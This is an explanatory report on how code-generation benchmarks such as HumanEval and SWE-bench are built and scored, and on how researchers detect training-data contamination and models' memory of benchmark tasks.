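# Choosing test tasks for AI code generation: training-data contamination, realistic complexity and sample size

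## How code-generation benchmarks work and what a score is taken to mean

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes code. The model attempts each task, a program checks whether the code works, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks it solved. AI companies routinely publish these scores when they release a model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), the launch post for a coding model, reports scores for eight models on five benchmarks, with the new model's ranging from 41.3 to 71.0.

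Companies, journalists and buyers treat a score on a finite list of tasks as a measure of general coding ability. Anthropic's announcement of two models, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), states that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding". Franzen (2026), in a news report from the same day, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, called the results "potentially industry-changing". Ganhotra, in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), cites a survey of 100 chief information officers who had come to use outside benchmark scores routinely when choosing a model. Ganhotra also imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a vendor's slides and reorganizes a team around the model. How safely a score can be generalized in this way depends on how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks and how they check the answers.

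### One task, from instruction to verdict

A benchmark task has an instruction, a starting state of the code and a grader, which is the set of tests or other checks that decide whether a solution passes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark built on real bug reports, that involves SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user found that the function kernS, which turns a typed formula into an algebraic expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code tried to read a variable before giving it a value. The instruction is the user's report, with the failing command and the error message. The starting state is the entire SymPy codebase as it stood before the developers fixed the bug.

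A model can open files only through a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs it on the tasks and collects its answers. With a modern harness, the model can search the codebase, edit files and run programs until it finishes its change. The harness saves that change as a patch, a file that lists the lines to delete and insert. The model never sees the tests.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) grades each task with a script that resets the codebase to its starting state, installs it, adds the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If the patch cannot be applied even after an automatic repair, the task counts as failed.

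There are two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before a correct fix and pass after it. In the SymPy task, one such test calls kernS on the formula from the bug report and compares the result with `2*x/(x-1)`; it crashes on the unrepaired code. Pass-to-pass tests must pass before and after the fix, and they catch patches that fix the bug but break something else. A task counts as solved only if every test of both kinds passes, so a patch that passes 50 of 51 tests gets no credit.

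The developers' fix is called the gold patch. The benchmark's makers run it in advance to prove that the task has a solution and to sort the tests into their two kinds. The script never compares the model's patch with the text of the gold patch, so a very different repair can pass. Some gold patches are tiny. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one for a bug that let Django, a web framework, accept usernames ending in a line break. The whole fix replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of two search patterns.

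### HumanEval and SWE-bench

Benchmark makers can write their own tasks or collect existing ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written tasks, along with Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Each task gives the model a short Python function's name, its inputs and a description, and the model has to write the rest. One task asks for a function that adds one to each number in a list, which takes a single line of code.

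Chen and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing problem sets. More than ten public repositories held answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces, and another benchmark of the time drew on those problems. Concern about leaked answers therefore shaped code benchmarks very early. The paper's other lasting choice was to grade programs by running tests. Earlier work had often scored a program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, which penalizes correct programs that are written differently.

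Jimenez and colleagues thought functions like these were too far from what software engineers do, so they took their tasks from GitHub. On GitHub, an issue is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers may merge. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after the fix, and dropped the candidate if the software would not install or if no test went from failing to passing. They also tried to drop tasks whose tests called a function newly named in the fix, since nobody could guess the name from the issue. The final benchmark has 2,294 tasks.

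| | HumanEval | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | written by hand for the benchmark | issues and merged fixes from 12 public projects |
| What the model starts from | the opening and description of one function | an issue and a codebase averaging 438,000 lines |
| Reference solution | the body of the function | on average 32.8 changed lines in 1.7 files |
| Tests per task, on average | 7.7 | 120.8, of which 9.1 are fail-to-pass |
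| Headline score at publication | 28.8% (Codex) | 1.96% (Claude 2) |

SWE-bench consists of mined tasks, which come from the public history of software projects. Mining takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it on newer issues, which Jimenez and colleagues counted as a main advantage. But the solution to a mined task has been public since the project merged it. The mix of tasks also depends on what the projects supply. Django accounts for 850 of the 2,294 tasks, and Flask, another web framework, for 11. HumanEval consists of authored tasks, which were written for the benchmark and had solutions that nobody had published as a fix. That protection weakens once the benchmark itself is online, so some makers now use held-out tasks, which they keep private.

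OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 with SWE-bench's makers. To build it, 93 software developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague instructions and for tests that would reject valid solutions, with three developers reviewing each task. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of these tasks in which at least one reviewer saw a serious flaw. It chose the final 500 from the rest, keeping as many of the most time-consuming ones as it could. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026.

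### From attempts to a score

The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore had the model attempt each task many times and reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. Say a model makes five attempts and two pass. There are ten ways to pick two attempts out of five, and in three of them both attempts are failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, simply the share of attempts that passed. If the benchmark has one other task, and the model solves it all five times, the benchmark's pass@1 is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and its pass@2 is 0.85.

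Chen and colleagues showed that computing 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 from the observed success rate of 0.4 gives an estimate that is too low on average, because it in effect allows the same failed attempt to be drawn twice. Their formula does not have this bias. If the model's true chance of success is p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the fraction in the formula is the share of all sets of k attempts in which every attempt failed.

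A pass@k score depends heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per task. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval tasks with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, but the larger figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the hundred programs is right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes pass@1 as often the figure of most interest for coding. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves with a single attempt, averaged over attempts where there are several. It does not measure how consistently a model solves the same task. A model that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

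Scores also depend on the harness (the software that runs the model on the tasks) and on the computing resources available during the test. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 had scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier subset of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. In internal experiments, Anthropic changed only the computing resources and found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points.

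### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contains a benchmark's tasks, their solutions or close equivalents. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) defines an exact duplicate as a training item that contains a benchmark task word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has different wording but the same logical core, so a model that learned to solve it could also solve the benchmark task.

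Spiesberger and colleagues take their example of a semantic duplicate from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python functions. One MBPP task is to turn a list containing other lists into a single flat list. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and works through it in a loop. In the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, the researchers found a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs share hardly a line, so a search for matching text would miss the pair. The researchers also count a training item as a duplicate if it poses a more general problem whose solution also solves the benchmark task. On that definition, writing a task by hand is a weak safeguard against duplicates when the task is simple. Public code must contain many functions that add one to every number in a list, for example, and Chen and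 colleagues conceded that their method did not guarantee novelty.

A model may also have trained on material related to a mined task, such as later versions of the same codebase with the fix already in place, or the project's release notes. OpenAI found an example in a Django task whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, although the issue does not explicitly ask for it. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was perhaps added around version 4.1, which is correct. Whether this counts as contamination is debatable, since an experienced Django developer might remember the release notes too. But it makes the score harder to apply to a company's private code, because no model has read release notes for that code.

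### When a score supports a general claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can move applications to a newer runtime, the platform that runs the code, such as a particular version of Python, Node.js or the Java virtual machine. The researcher takes five sample applications from GitHub, like those that web framework makers publish as demonstrations. The model tries to upgrade each one, and the researcher then runs the application's own tests. Four of the five applications pass, and the researcher reports that the model can upgrade applications.

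The model's upgrades indisputably passed the tests in four cases. For the general claim to hold, the model must also not have seen the answers in training, the five applications must resemble the ones the claim is about, the grading must be correct, and there must be enough tasks.

The model may well have seen the answers to these tasks already. People copy sample applications freely, and the maintainers often upgrade them when a new runtime comes out. If the maintainers upgraded these applications before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, the model may have trained on the finished upgrades. It could then succeed on all five and still fail on an application whose upgrade nobody has published.

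Private applications would remove that doubt, but they would not by themselves make the tasks representative. Sample applications are small, tidy and written so that strangers can follow them. The applications that businesses pay people to upgrade are seldom like that. Which model is better at coding depends on the work. In Cognition's own table, Kimi K3.1 beats SWE-2.1 by almost ten points on Terminal-Bench 4.1 but loses to it by more than twenty on FrontierCode 2.0.

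Anthropic's rule of thumb for grading is that two experts, judging independently, should agree on whether a solution passes. The tests that come with a sample application may not meet that standard. For example, tests that never load the payment page will pass an upgrade that breaks it. Tests will also fail a sound upgrade if they require the exact text of an error message that the new runtime words differently.

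With only five applications in the test, one more success or failure would have changed the result by twenty percentage points. Running the test ten times on each application would show how reliably the model handles these five, but not how it would handle a sixth. Professional benchmarks have the same limitation. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks on private codebases licensed from companies, which largely meets the demands for unseen and realistic tasks. Eight combinations of model and harness were each run eight times per task, giving 640 scored runs, and the leading combination solved 38.8%. The number of tasks needed depends on the claim. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 for a team starting to test its own product, because early changes tend to have large effects, and more when the effects are smaller.

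Contamination and lax tests raise a score, over-strict tests lower it, and a small or unrepresentative set of tasks can do either. These effects may even cancel out, and nobody could tell from the score. Claiming only that one model is better than another doesn't help much, because one of the two may have trained on the answers and the other not.

Researchers have used several methods to study whether models saw benchmark answers during training. When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for benchmark tasks, as Spiesberger and colleagues did. The leading companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders test the models for signs of memorization, for instance by asking for a task's gold patch. Other researchers deliberately train a model on benchmark tasks and measure how much its score rises, or compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its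 training cutoff.

Evidence on graders comes mostly from experts who check tasks by hand and researchers who write additional tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) extended HumanEval's tests and found that models' pass rates fell by up to 19.3% at pass@1 and 28.9% at pass@100, so a good deal of the code that passed the original tests was wrong. Evidence on whether tasks are representative comes from surveys and records that show what developers ask coding tools to do and which changes they accept. Statistical theory can give the margin of error for a set of tasks of any size, provided that the tasks are roughly a random sample of the work in question.

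## Searching training data for benchmark tasks

Most findings from searching published training data for coding tasks come from a few collections: the Pile and The Stack, which both hold large amounts of public code from GitHub; The Stack v2, a bigger successor; and the training data of Olmo 3. These collections are too large to read through, so researchers use a program to pick out likely matches. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), for example, checked about 1.7 trillion pairs of items to compare 83 software benchmarks with the training data of one model family, StarCoder. How much contamination researchers find depends heavily on what the program treats as similar.

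### Matching strings of words

The programs that need the least computing look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or symbols. Two texts share an 8-gram, for example, if eight words in a row are identical. Developers use this test mainly for decontamination, which means deleting benchmark material from the data before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes how the developers indexed the 8-grams of 208 benchmarks, scanned all their training data for them, and deleted the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks whose scores they report. In the worst-affected dataset, 0.026% of documents matched. Even that small a share of training documents could matter, because a few hundred documents could cover every task in a benchmark the size of HumanEval. The developers also state that their filter cannot find paraphrased or translated tasks.

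String matching also produces false positives. In a case study for *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, the researchers found that 907 of 404,720 files shared a 13-gram with a benchmark solution. A single task accounted for 380 of them, because its PHP solution contains a common way of splitting a list. The researchers concluded that most of the 907 files were not copied solutions, but deleted them all to be safe.

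### Looser matching: HumanEval and MBPP

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) made an early attempt to find near matches as well as identical strings. They took the reference solution of each HumanEval and MBPP task and slid a window of the same length through the files of the Pile and The Stack, one character at a time. At each position they computed the edit distance between the solution and the text in the window, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The window helps because a matching function may be in a long file among unrelated ones. For each task they kept the 500 closest passages and ran them through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs that compares grammatical structure, so renaming variables makes no difference.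 Each passage received the higher of its edit-distance and Dolos scores, on a scale up to 100.

Riddell and colleagues found perfect matches in The Stack for 20.8% of 500 MBPP tasks and 18.9% of HumanEval tasks. The figures for the Pile were 3.6% and 12.2%. The Stack's developers had already run a string-matching filter against both benchmarks.

StarCoderBase solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP tasks with the closest matches in its training data, The Stack, and only 22% of the tenth with the most distant matches. Riddell and colleagues checked whether the closely matched tasks were simply easier, using a second model, CodeGen-NL, which trained on the Pile. Of the 104 MBPP tasks with a perfect match in The Stack, only two also had one in the Pile, so CodeGen-NL had presumably seen few of these solutions. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 tasks and 33.8% of the others. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5%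 of the 104, below its average of 19.6% on the whole benchmark, so the tasks were not generally easier. The same check does not work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 tasks with a match in the Pile also had one in The Stack.

The match counts are rough and can be too high or too low. One MBPP task is to count the positive numbers in a list, and Dolos gave a perfect score to a function that counts the values that are zero or less, because the two programs have the same structure. Riddell and colleagues also searched for only one solution per task, and only in the GitHub part of the Pile and the Python part of The Stack, so they would have missed a different correct solution or the same solution written in Java.

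### Searching by meaning: the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, which share a task's logic but not its wording. They searched about 260 GB of text, made up of a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data (pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training) and all the data from the later stages that taught it to follow instructions.

They began with an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity,

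cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors and |a| is the length of vector a. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 that the texts have little in common. Embedding the whole sample took two days on eight high-end graphics processors. For each benchmark task and each of five training datasets, the researchers then drew candidates from the most similar 0.1% of items, taking either the 100 closest or 100 at random.

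High similarity doesn't prove that two tasks are the same. Only 60–85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. In the second stage, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, therefore labelled each pair as a duplicate or not. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then reviewed the pairs that Flash had flagged.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs in which both items posed the same task. When the benchmark task was a special case of the training item, it missed 16.5% of the pairs for MBPP and 30.4% for CodeForces, a benchmark of programming-contest tasks. It wrongly counted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates.

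Every MBPP task and 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces tasks had at least one semantic duplicate among their closest matches. Checking only the single closest match would have found duplicates for 90% of MBPP tasks but only 28.4% of CodeForces tasks. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because they searched a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed more duplicates than it falsely reported.

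For MBPP that seems right. The researchers estimate that about 40% of the top 0.1% of matches are true duplicates, far more than a judge with a 5% error rate could produce by mistake. The CodeForces figure is less certain. The researchers confirmed 1,150 pairs there, about 2.5 per task, from up to 500 candidates per task. A false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce that many, and a hand check of 190 pairs is too small to rule out such a low rate. However, about 15% of the confirmed pairs are clearly duplicates, since they restate the contest task almost word for word.

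### Why filters leave most duplicates in place

Spiesberger and colleagues also rebuilt the decontamination filters that AI companies described in their model releases, added some standard alternatives, and ran them all on their confirmed duplicate pairs. The table gives the share of pairs that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared string of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
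| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Overlap of 80% or more, with a 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detection of copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Embedding model for code, similarity of 0.8 or more | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates. A short pair from the study shows why. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and its reference solution is in Python:

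```python
def volume_sphere(r):
    volume = (4/3) * math.pi * r * r * r
    return volume
```

The search turned up this C++ function in the pretraining data:

```cpp
double VolSphere(double x){
    return (4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3);
}
```

The longest string the two programs share is `(4/3) *`, which is much too short for a filter that requires a match of 50 characters or 13 symbols in a row. Comparing the programs' structure would not help much either, because one multiplies the radius out and the other calls a power function. The C++ version is also wrong: C++ drops the remainder when it divides the whole numbers 4 and 3, so the factor becomes 1. The judge labelled the pair equivalent anyway because it was told to compare the tasks and ignore the code. A model could still learn the formula from the C++ version.

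The percentages probably somewhat understate how well the filters work. Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated this data, so they may have removed some of the easy matches before the search. Filters also need to be applied to the right data. In one of Olmo 3's later training datasets, Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark for which the developers had reported scores. The developers have since corrected this.

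### How much similarity counts as contamination

The sphere example also raises an objection to the 100% figure for MBPP. The formula is in school textbooks, so any model worth testing has probably seen it. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) argues that overlap on such basic operations does not necessarily mean that a benchmark has leaked. Much like the search of the Olmo 3 data, its detection method uses an embedding model to find candidate pairs and a language model to judge them, but it then discards any pair that contains a trivial task. It grades the remaining pairs as functionally identical, nearly identical (for example, one task asks for the largest number in a list and the other for that number and its position), or different tasks with shared logic.

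Di and colleagues tested the method on 540 hand-labelled pairs, where it reached an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are contaminated with the share of contaminated pairs that are flagged. Three older approaches did far worse, including a string-based search and the method of Riddell and colleagues. The comparison depends on how contamination is defined, because nearly half of the pairs counted as contaminated shared only their logic, which a string search is not designed to detect.

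Spiesberger and colleagues' broad definition has a similar effect on their results. When they had a language model sort their duplicates by type, the largest group in both benchmarks was pairs of different problems that use the same algorithm, which made up 42.9% of the sorted MBPP pairs and 63.2% of the sorted CodeForces pairs. Whether these count as contamination depends on what the score is meant to show. Familiarity with routine functions is hardly a flaw if the score is meant to show that a model can write them, but even shared logic matters if it is meant to show that the model can solve problems it has not met before. Someone choosing tasks can avoid much of the dispute by leaving out tasks so generic that training data is bound to contain them.

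### Repositories that already contain the fix

Bug-fixing benchmarks such as SWE-bench take their tasks from popular open-source projects, which are also in most collections of training code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched The Stack v2 for the source repositories and gold patches of six such benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Language | Repositories in The Stack v2 | Gold patches in The Stack v2 |
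|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 100% | 78.9% |
| BugsInPy | Python | 100% | 67.0% |
| BugSwarm | Python | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench (Java part) | Java | 100% | 62.4% |
| Defects4J | Java | 100% | 71.8% |
| GrowingBugs | Java | 97.8% | 78.0% |

Training data can contain a benchmark's answers even if nobody copied the benchmark into it. People who assemble training data usually download the latest version of each project, because a model trained on old code would suggest outdated functions. Once the maintainers merge a fix, it normally stays in the code and appears in every later snapshot (a copy of the project at one moment). For example, one SWE-bench Verified task comes from astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and its whole gold patch changes the end of one line from `= 1` to `= right`. Any astropy snapshot from after the merge contains the corrected line,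 so a model trained on that snapshot has the answer in its training data as ordinary code.

The corrected line reveals less than a solved exercise would, since nothing in the file links it to the bug report. But the report may also be in the training data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes collecting issues and pull requests from GitHub as well as code. Decontamination covered HumanEval, MBPP and three other benchmarks, none of which tests bug fixing in existing projects.

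Updating a project does not reliably remove an old fix from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that for roughly 3% of the Python tasks and 10% of the Java tasks, the patch was no longer in the project's current code but was still in The Stack v2. They attribute this to outdated copies of the code in other repositories.

The survey by Zhou and colleagues found much less overlap. On average, they found 4.8% of the tasks in Python benchmarks in StarCoder's training data, 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C and C++. For SWE-bench Verified, they found 10.6% of the tasks, whereas Wu and colleagues found 78.9% of the patches. The two teams searched different versions of the data, but the bigger difference is what they counted. Zhou and colleagues looked for training items that nearly duplicated a whole benchmark item. Their program flagged a pair only if the number of distinct two-word sequences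 the items shared was at least 70% of the number in both together. If a function with 50 such sequences appears word for word in a file with 1,000, the overlap is 50/1,000, or 5%, and the program does not flag it. A low average from such a search is therefore weak evidence that the answers are absent from the training data.

The matches it does find are reliable, because two people checked each of the 6,643 flagged pairs. Leakage can vary widely between benchmarks. All of QuixBugs, a small set of programs with one bug each, was in the training data, as was 55.7% of BigCloneBench, a benchmark for recognizing copied code. An average over many benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular one has leaked.

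Some developers now exclude whole repositories from training data. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model, describes recording three million sessions of AI agents working on software projects, leaving out every repository used in SWE-bench and all forks of those repositories (copies made by other GitHub users). *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) points out that excluding repositories by name can miss copied code, because programmers often paste a library's files into their own projects. The researchers therefore also compared digital fingerprints of individual files, and dropped training items that shared a 15-gram with a gold patch. Fingerprints identify exact copies of a file in any repository, but they miss a copy if even one character has changed.

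### Closed data and the size of the effect

Researchers cannot run these searches on the leading companies' training data, which is closed. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed collections to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's, because they are larger and developers increasingly generate rephrased versions of existing material to train on. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it or tell how well the companies filter their data. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed decontamination in nine model releases, and only Gemini 2.5's mentioned a method based on meaning, without giving details. Wu and colleagues instead use a tool that queries a closed model to infer which repositories it was trained on.

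Even when the training data is open, finding a test task in it does not show how much that exposure helped the model. Riddell and colleagues describe an MBPP task to find the closest number smaller than n, where the solution just returns n − 1. The Stack contains at least ten close matches for that solution, but StarCoderBase still got the task wrong, perhaps because nothing linked such a common line of code to the task's description.

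Comparing scores on leaked and clean tasks can overstate the effect of leakage. Zhou and colleagues found that StarCoder-7B's pass@1 on APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises, was 4.9 times higher on the leaked tasks than on the rest, but leaked tasks may also be easier. In the CodeForces data, Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates more often for the easier tasks. Riddell and colleagues could partly correct for difficulty because they had a second model trained on different data. A firmer estimate requires control over what a model trains on, so Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned models on duplicates.

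## Testing closed models for memory of benchmark tasks

Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data, but they can ask the model questions that it is unlikely to answer correctly unless it has seen a particular task. A correct answer may still be a guess, because programmers follow conventions, many benchmark fixes are short, and issue descriptions often contain hints about the solution.

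With open models, researchers can also measure the probability a model gives each word of a text, which tends to be unusually high if the text was in its training data. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, took this measurement on several sets of real bugs. They also gave each model the start of a passage from a repaired file and checked whether its next five tokens (words or pieces of words) matched the original. CodeGen-multi, an older model, matched 82% of the time on Defects4J, a widely used set of Java bugs. On new projects from 2024, the models still averaged 47–48%, which shows how much code is predictable. Closed models usually return only text, so researchers have to rely on the answers alone.

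### Naming the file that needs fixing

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file had to change. The models could not open the project or list its files. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch.

A high score on this test proves little by itself. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn gets an error when passing an option to the RidgeClassifierCV class. The user's report shows which part of the library the class comes from, so a developer who knows scikit-learn could plausibly guess the file. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on other tasks from SWE-bench, on newer issues from the same 12 projects, and on issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and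 PyTorch. The averages below come from the values in their charts.

| Source of the issues | Tasks | OpenAI o3 | Average of ten models | Average where the issue gives no path or import |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other projects | 245 | 55% | 50% | 37% |

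The paper's summary gives 53% as the best result on the other projects, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. The gap is about 20 points either way, and it remains when the issue mentions no file.

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized individual SWE-bench tasks and also do better on the benchmark's 12 projects in general. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. On newer issues from those 12 projects, the models did no better than on issues from other projects, so general familiarity with the projects cannot explain the high scores on SWE-bench. Clearer issue texts cannot explain much either. OpenAI's reviewers removed vague issues when they selected tasks for SWE-bench Verified, but the models did almost as well on the SWE-bench tasks left out. However, newer issues may be harder to locate, for example because a mature project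 has fewer simple bugs left.

### Filling in deleted code

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occurred in the repaired function. For Claude 4 Opus, this was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other projects.

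A repair leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model could score well by remembering the old version. The researchers also compared the answers with the unrepaired functions. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the repaired version by only a few percentage points. On newer issues, most models' answers were closer to the unrepaired version. The experiment is good evidence that models remember the code around these bugs, but weaker evidence that they remember the fixes.

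In a third test, the models saw only the lines before each change, without the issue, and had to continue the file. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The researchers ran this test only on this benchmark, so it is unclear how many matches were short, predictable lines.

### Asking for the patch itself

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to get those details out of the other model. It could reword its questions, change the general instructions or write the first words of the reply. Another model graded each reply for contamination, from none to strong. OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away, and its staff read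 the examples of strong contamination that it published.

In one of them, Gemini received only the identifier django-11099 and a request for the task's text and patch. The task is to fix a Django bug that let usernames end in a line break. Gemini named the right file and reproduced both changed lines, with the correct line numbers. Any good programmer might write the same fix for this bug, but nobody could work out the line numbers from an identifier.

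Claude Opus 4.5's example is less conclusive. When asked about a task from the astronomy library astropy, it recited a comment and four lines of code word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in astropy's code before the fix. Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix or the benchmark.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model recalled, so its examples show that contamination exists but not how common it is. It also ran the procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. There it found far fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a whole gold patch.

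In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts question the models and judge their answers. The experts split each issue into pieces, ordered from broad to specific. They first showed the model the task's identifier and a few pieces, then added more in each round. After every round, they looked for correct details that had not yet appeared in the conversation. They graded the results as no recall, recall of a file or function name, recall of the idea behind the repair, or recall of actual lines from the patch or tests. Every model showed what the researchers call clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled patch or test details on more than 18%.

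The 18% figure is more reliable than the 65%, which appears to include tasks for which a model named only the right file or function. Liang and colleagues' models named the right file for half of the issues from outside the benchmark. A model can also work out the idea behind a repair from reading enough of the issue. The researchers do not report testing this procedure on fresh tasks, which would have shown how often the experts mistake a good guess for a memory. They then rewrote the projects' code and measured how far scores fell.

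### Comparing answers from separate sessions

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) is based on the idea that a model's answers should be the same every time if it memorized the solution, but will vary if it works the solution out. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, five times each, in separate conversations that contained only the issue. The temperature, which controls randomness, was zero, but answers can still differ slightly for technical reasons.

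On each of two Django tasks, including the username one, all five patches were identical character for character. The model produced them within six seconds, without any analysis first, and they passed the tests even though it had not been given the code. On six other tasks, the answers varied and began with an analysis. On the ninth task, from astropy, the answers were nearly identical but did not match the gold patch. Song suggests that the model had memorized someone else's solution.

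Identical answers can also mean that a task is easy. Both Django fixes add or change only two lines, whereas Song picked the three comparison tasks partly because models usually fail them. Easy tasks too recent for the model to have seen would have made a better comparison. Song also reports a perfect separation between contaminated and clean tasks, but sorted the tasks into these groups after seeing the results. The method is promising, but it was tested on only nine tasks and one model and needs a larger trial.

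### BenchChecker: inferring exposure from the project's history

Wu and colleagues wrote a program, BenchChecker, that checks for contamination without asking the model for the fix. It first tests whether the model was trained on the project a task comes from, then checks whether the fix was in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If both are true, the model has probably seen the fix, because model developers usually train on recent copies of a project.

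For the first step, the program cuts passages from the project just before a chosen word and asks the model to continue. A hit means that at least one of the model's many continuations contains the word. The passages have to meet three conditions:

- The passage follows a pattern that recurs within the project, because models memorize repeated text more readily.
- The missing word is rare in other projects, so general knowledge of programming won't supply it.
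- The words before it give little away. The program checks this with a small language model, which has memorized less and should find the missing word hard to predict.

Each condition matters. In a trial on one open model, the full method correctly identified whether each project was in the training data. Without the first condition, it found only 43% of the projects that were in the data. It wrongly flagged 49% of the projects that were not in the data without the second condition, and 32% without the third.

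The program then asks whether there are more hits than chance would produce. Suppose a model that has never seen the project gets a hit with probability P₀ on each query. The probability of at least k hits in n independent queries is

p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n.

With 20 queries and a chance rate of 0.1, one would expect two hits. If the model gets six, the formula gives p ≈ 0.011, so an unfamiliar project would produce a result this high only about once in 90 trials. The usual threshold is 0.05, and the program would conclude that the model trained on the project. (In practice it also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.)

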